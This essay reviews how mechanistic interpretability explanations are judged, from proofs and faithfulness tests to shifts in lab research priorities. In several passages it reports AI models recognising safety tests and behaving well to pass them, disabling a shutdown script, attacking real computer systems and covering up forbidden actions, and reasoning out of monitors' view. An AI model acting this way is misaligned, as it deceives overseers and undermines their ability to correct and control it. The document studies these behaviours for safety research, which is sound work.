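They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

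| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's paths and check simplified inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second method works because correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on more complicated ones. For example, the proof can cover the input 10, 50, 20, 30 by checking only inputs that contain 50, end in 30 and include at most one of 10 and 20. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

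When the explanation doesn't specify what some part of the network contributes, the proof must assume the worst case, so an inaccurate explanation gives a weaker guarantee. Gross and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks under the same kind of proof. The guarantee tended to be higher in networks where the simple pattern of attending to larger numbers accounted for more of the attention head's behaviour.

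This is a good answer to the copying problem, and it should also discourage overcomplicated translations, since a proof would have to account for what they compute. But it can greatly underrate good explanations. The networks' accuracy stayed at 99.9% when the position-dependent part of the attention scores was set to zero, so that part evidently doesn't matter, but a proof still has to allow for it. The guarantee also became useless when Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, although the real error was small. The 70.2% therefore reflects both the difficulty of writing a short proof and what the explanation leaves out.

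They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in deeper networks. If so, even a very good explanation of a language model might not lead to a useful proof. A short proof also doesn't make an explanation unique, because two different explanations could allow equally short proofs.

### Comparing the steps as well as the outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also gives activations close to the network's own at each layer, over some chosen set of inputs. If a network sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one, an explanation based on swapping neighbouring numbers gives the right outputs but the wrong steps.

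Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn a similar idea into tests. They write the explanation as a program with one step for each component of the network, along with translations from activations to the program's values and back. They then estimate how often each of four conditions fails:

| | Internal values should match | Final output should stay the same |
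|---|---|---|
| Run the program from the start up to some step | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| Run one step of the program on the network's own values | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

The conditions in the right-hand column are rebuild tests, because the program replaces part of the network. Testing one step at a time isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 50%.

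Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has five variables and ten conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The first layer seems to group the variables into conditions, and the second seems to check the 32 possible combinations of true and false, using 34 neurons that each respond to certain combinations.

They compared two accounts of these neurons. In the simple account, a neuron is active if any of a particular set of combinations makes the formula true. The detailed account also allows some combinations to make a neuron less active. The error rates, given as upper limits with 95% confidence, were:

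| Account | Wrong about at least one neuron | Network's answer changed after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A rebuild test that compared only outputs would favour the simple account, although it is clearly worse at predicting what the neurons do.

The four conditions don't rule out Sutter and colleagues' problem, because they don't limit how complicated the translations can be. A translation that recognises the input could make any correct program pass. Even the simple translations in this experiment affected the results. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but when they put the program's values back into the network, they set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed the network's answer on 13.5% of formulas for the simple account and 24.9% for the detailed one.

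The results also depend on which internal values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two internal values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, one step of the explanation failed on every input.

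Copied weights pass all of these tests, since every step matches and nothing needs translating. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a program that people can understand, but they consider this subjective and don't try to define it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to compress the network's workings in a way that helps people understand them. They think the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals, since guaranteeing that a system is safe takes more precision than steering it roughly. These requirements are reasonable, but they mean that comparing the steps can show only that an explanation is accurate, not that anyone understands it.

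### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

Some explanations that look different may be equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks work the same way, without having to write down how either works.

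Sun and Toneva make altered copies of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations are more similar to its altered copy's or to the other network's. A score of 0 means that each network always resembles its own copy more, and 1 means that it resembles both equally overall.

They tried this on networks based on six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Pairs of networks based on the same program scored high. Pairs based on different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting program with a counting program averaged only 0.01. The test detected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

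On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored an average of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits, but models in the same family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The test also requires researchers to know which parts lie outside the circuit. It could help them check whether a rebuilt network works like the original, but a perfect copy would also pass, and researchers couldn't tell from a high score what the shared method is.

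Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that even if the explanations really are different, this may be harmless as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. Physicists already accept something similar. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

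This is a good reply when the explanations agree on new inputs and under interventions, but passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that they will. In the invented XOR network, someone who thinks only p and q matter would expect removing them to stop the network from computing XOR, but it would still compute XOR using r and s. New inputs exposed a similar problem in Drori's circuits for choosing "him" or "her".

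Anyone who relies on this reply therefore needs to test the competing explanations on inputs and interventions that weren't used to find them. If several still make correct predictions, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

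## Should interpretability be judged by rebuilding?

Rebuilding a network from its explanation is a good test of whether the explanation is complete. It doesn't measure usefulness well, because some plans for making AI safe need a nearly complete explanation while others need only a reliable clue. Researchers who disagree about the rebuild test therefore often disagree about what interpretability is for.

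### Why hold explanations to this standard?

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for its many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Many of its methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a specific alternative.

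A rebuild makes such comparisons easy to set up. Researchers can compare its results with those from deleting the same part, or from rebuilding it with no explanation or the wrong one. A vague explanation usually does badly, as the one-sentence descriptions of Pythia's features did.

A rebuild can also expose what an explanation leaves out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a conversation between AI safety researchers, one speaker doubts that a neuron known for detecting French does only that. Several neurons may be active on French text, and they can't all be doing the same job. If the neuron's activation is 4 on one French sentence and 1 on another, the explanation "active on French" might predict 2.5 for both. Each prediction is off by 1.5, and later layers may use that difference. A rebuild discards these differences, so it performs worse if they matter.

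Small, well-tested explanations might eventually support larger ones. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, argues that questions about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematics, and that researchers could try to break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. But the explanation of each circuit would have to be very accurate, because small errors can build up when parts are combined, as they do in full replacement models.

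### Uses that need a complete explanation

Researchers can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism by finding it, but to show that it contains none, they have to know that no unexplained part could contain one. One proposal, called enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël calls this very poorly specified and says that similar attempts with vision models didn't quite work.

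An excellent rebuild score wouldn't rule out a hidden behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million, and the rebuilt version lacks that behaviour. If the two models' losses differ by 10 on that prompt and nowhere else, their average losses differ by only 0.00001.

People could avoid this problem by using the rebuilt version, or the knowledge in the explanation, instead of the original network. An undiscovered mechanism would then do no harm, because the network containing it would not be in use.

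Evan Hubinger described one such plan in 2019, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In "microscope AI", researchers train a network to predict something, study it to find out what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. For example, they might train a network to predict which materials conduct electricity well, extract a rule and check it in a laboratory. If they miss part of what the network has learned, they lose some knowledge but don't put anyone in danger. The explanation can be valuable even if it reproduces little of the network, as long as the rule is true of materials. But people have to understand the explanation, which most rebuild tests don't check. The plan also requires people to give up the convenience of letting the network act, but companies already deploy language models as agents.

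Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed another plan in *Provably safe systems* (2023). AI tools would extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and produce a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check it. The program extraction by Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues is a small step in this direction.

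The code in this plan doesn't have to copy the network faithfully. If the network sorts most lists correctly and the code sorts all of them, the difference is an improvement. The hard part is specifying what the code should do. "The output contains the same numbers in increasing order" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to write an equally precise specification for "never helps anyone commit a crime".

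### How much has to be explained?

In the 2023 conversation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that interpretability was far from useful, partly because its explanations accounted for so little of what models do. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave many of the answers.

Greenblatt's argument starts from the fact that much of a language model's improvement over a simple baseline comes from easy predictions, such as basic grammar. The baseline predicts text only from how common each word or pair of words is. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation recovering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

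An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score almost 98% without covering anything only GPT-4 can do. Greenblatt worried that an explanation that scored 90% would cover only abilities that were never dangerous. The sceptics in the conversation suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models.

Nanda called this "a compelling point" but doubted that useful explanations need to reach 99%. One reason was that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is uneven, and much of the difference that matters for safety may come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. An explanation of those places would be valuable even if its average score were low.

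This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but it doesn't show that current explanations cover the crucial places. Researchers could test whether they do by scoring an explanation only on tasks where the newer model succeeds and the older one fails.

Nanda also answered that some of the lost performance may come from the test itself. Replacing part of a network can change the scale of its activations or upset a balance between two attention heads, even if the explanation is right about the main mechanism. A sceptic asked why anyone should assume this rather than that the explanation is wrong in an important way. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model around the replacement. That would repair some of the accidental damage, but it could also train the model to compensate for a bad explanation.

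Nanda's favourite example of a well-explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying of earlier words. The researchers could explain 77% of its effect on ordinary text, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation. A sceptic replied that 30% to 40% isn't a complete explanation, and that the standard might need to be closer to "many nines of reliability".

The sceptics also suggested a different kind of rebuild. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, explain how the large model does the task, and add a component based on that explanation to the small model. They would aim to close 80% of the performance gap. If the small model scored 20% on the task and the large one 90%, the improved small model would need to score 76%.

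This test would give no credit for explaining grammar, because the small model already gets grammar right. The test would also need a control like the one Mehta and colleagues used, since a programmer might write a component that solves the task without studying the large model.

### Google DeepMind chooses practical tasks

Nanda's team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they propose judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future models.

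The team partly blames reconstruction scores for the change. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this mostly false. It still considers autoencoders good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it has information about a particular person.

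A tool can pass a practical test and fail a rebuild test. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, one researcher guesses that sparse autoencoders can be useful even if putting their reconstructions into a model hurts its performance as much as a large cut in training compute would. That seems plausible, because a tool that reveals one hidden goal is useful even if it misses most of the model's other knowledge.

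*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the new approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it was recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They discovered that the 0% was misleading without explaining the whole model or even using a sparse autoencoder.

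Partial understanding may be enough if other safeguards cover the gaps. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people "muddle through". If a harmful plan involves one concept and comes up three times, a tool that can detect the concept will miss all three occasions only 0.1% of the time. But there is a 10% chance that the concept is one the tool never detects, so the overall chance of missing the plan is about 10%. The tool could still be useful alongside other safeguards, but it couldn't show that a model is safe.

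The main danger of proxy tasks is that researchers get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail on real deception. They recommend regularly looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their proposal, objects that they don't say who should do this, when, or how.

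*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that practical benchmarks will draw researchers away from trying to understand models. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than methods that don't, yet the two have to compete on the same benchmarks. Researchers will then keep the methods that score well, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

This worry has some basis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who needed only a detector would rightly choose the classifier, even though the neurons reveal more about the model. The objection is therefore about who funds research whose benefits come later.

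One commenter on the DeepMind proposal argued similarly that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, so demanding a practical result within a few years might prevent the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They report that their own team disagrees about the right balance.

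### Anthropic turns to present safety problems

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into understandable parts. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. But Lindsey (December 3, 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models think at several levels of abstraction.

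Lindsey's reasons come mainly from changes in the models:

- Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring may therefore depend increasingly on activations.
- Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.
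- The team wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

These are reasons to hurry, but they would apply even if full decomposition were going well, and they don't show that it is impossible. If more of a model's reasoning is hidden, relying on an incomplete account of its activations also becomes more dangerous. A team that can't wait for a complete account may still be right to use the tools it has.

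### The case for continuing

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's studies of GPT-4 autoencoders and weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao points to circuits that have become both simpler and more faithful. The essay is Gao's personal opinion and stresses debugging as a use for such understanding.

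Gao's standard is close to the rebuild test. A circuit should be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and should maintain performance under causal scrubbing or a better successor. Gao admits that no such criterion is watertight, but says that this isn't what holds the field back. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests proposed, so researchers have to use weaker tests and move to stricter ones as their methods improve.

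This is a reasonable way to use a standard that nobody can yet meet. A test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better, so it can't guide everyday research. But if researchers drop the strict test, they may forget how much the weaker ones leave out. They also have an incentive to avoid a stricter test, because it makes the same work look worse.

The ambitious approach still has many supporters. The *Reverse engineering* entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it.

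Some researchers are ambitious about understanding networks but reject reconstruction as the method. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* criticises training a second model to reconstruct a network's activations and then studying that model instead. Cammarata, who helped write the handmade curve detectors, now thinks the original neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job when their positive and negative activity was counted separately, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

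If this holds up, rebuilding a language model from its explanation looks more feasible. But the 90% is the share of neurons with an understandable role, and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour anyone has reproduced. A description such as "active on French" gives a neuron's main role, but could leave out differences in activation that later layers depend on. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions more directly by using them to recognise text that activates a neuron, simulate its activations and write new inputs for it.

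### What would other standards miss?

Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers who aim to understand a model can test their understanding by predicting its behaviour on new inputs. Surprising predictions are good evidence, as when OpenAI's researchers predicted that very long lists would make a model close too few brackets. But people can also predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism. In Liu and Yang's medical experiments, Astra's formulas were just as accurate when it had no access to the weights.

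A successful intervention shows that researchers can change a behaviour, which is often what they want, but not that they know why the change worked. Nanda and colleagues studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning, without examining its activations, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they told it that shutting down came first, it always complied.

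An intervention can also appear to work while leaving the cause in place. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who measured only the models' answers could have concluded that it was gone.

**Finding planted flaws** is closer to what a safety auditor does. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar test for natural language autoencoders. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how often a method succeeds.

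Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, which is the weakness of this standard. Shone and Dunlap, for instance, looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. If a flaw arises gradually during ordinary training, there may be no clean version to compare against. Auditors who find every planted flaw have also shown only that they can find the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant.

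The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposes using a network's weights to estimate its average behaviour over a range of inputs, without running it on a sample of them. ARC aims to match or beat the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation.

This could help with behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a network does something harmful only when two features are active together, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the features are independent, both are active on one input in 100 million, and a test on a million inputs will almost certainly miss the behaviour. But if the weights show that both features respond to the same phrase, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), propose this general approach of assuming that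 quantities are independent until an argument shows how they are related.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate how likely small transformers are to produce rare outputs. Extrapolating from the models' activations worked better than ordinary sampling, but worse than sampling inputs likely to produce the output and correcting for how unusual those inputs were.

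ARC's standard addresses the rare behaviours that an average rebuild score hides, but it requires precise definitions of the behaviour and the range of inputs. An estimate that is correct for ordinary conversations may not hold for a user who searches for unusual prompts. The standard also doesn't require that a person can understand the calculation, so a method could meet it perfectly and still be useless for microscope AI.
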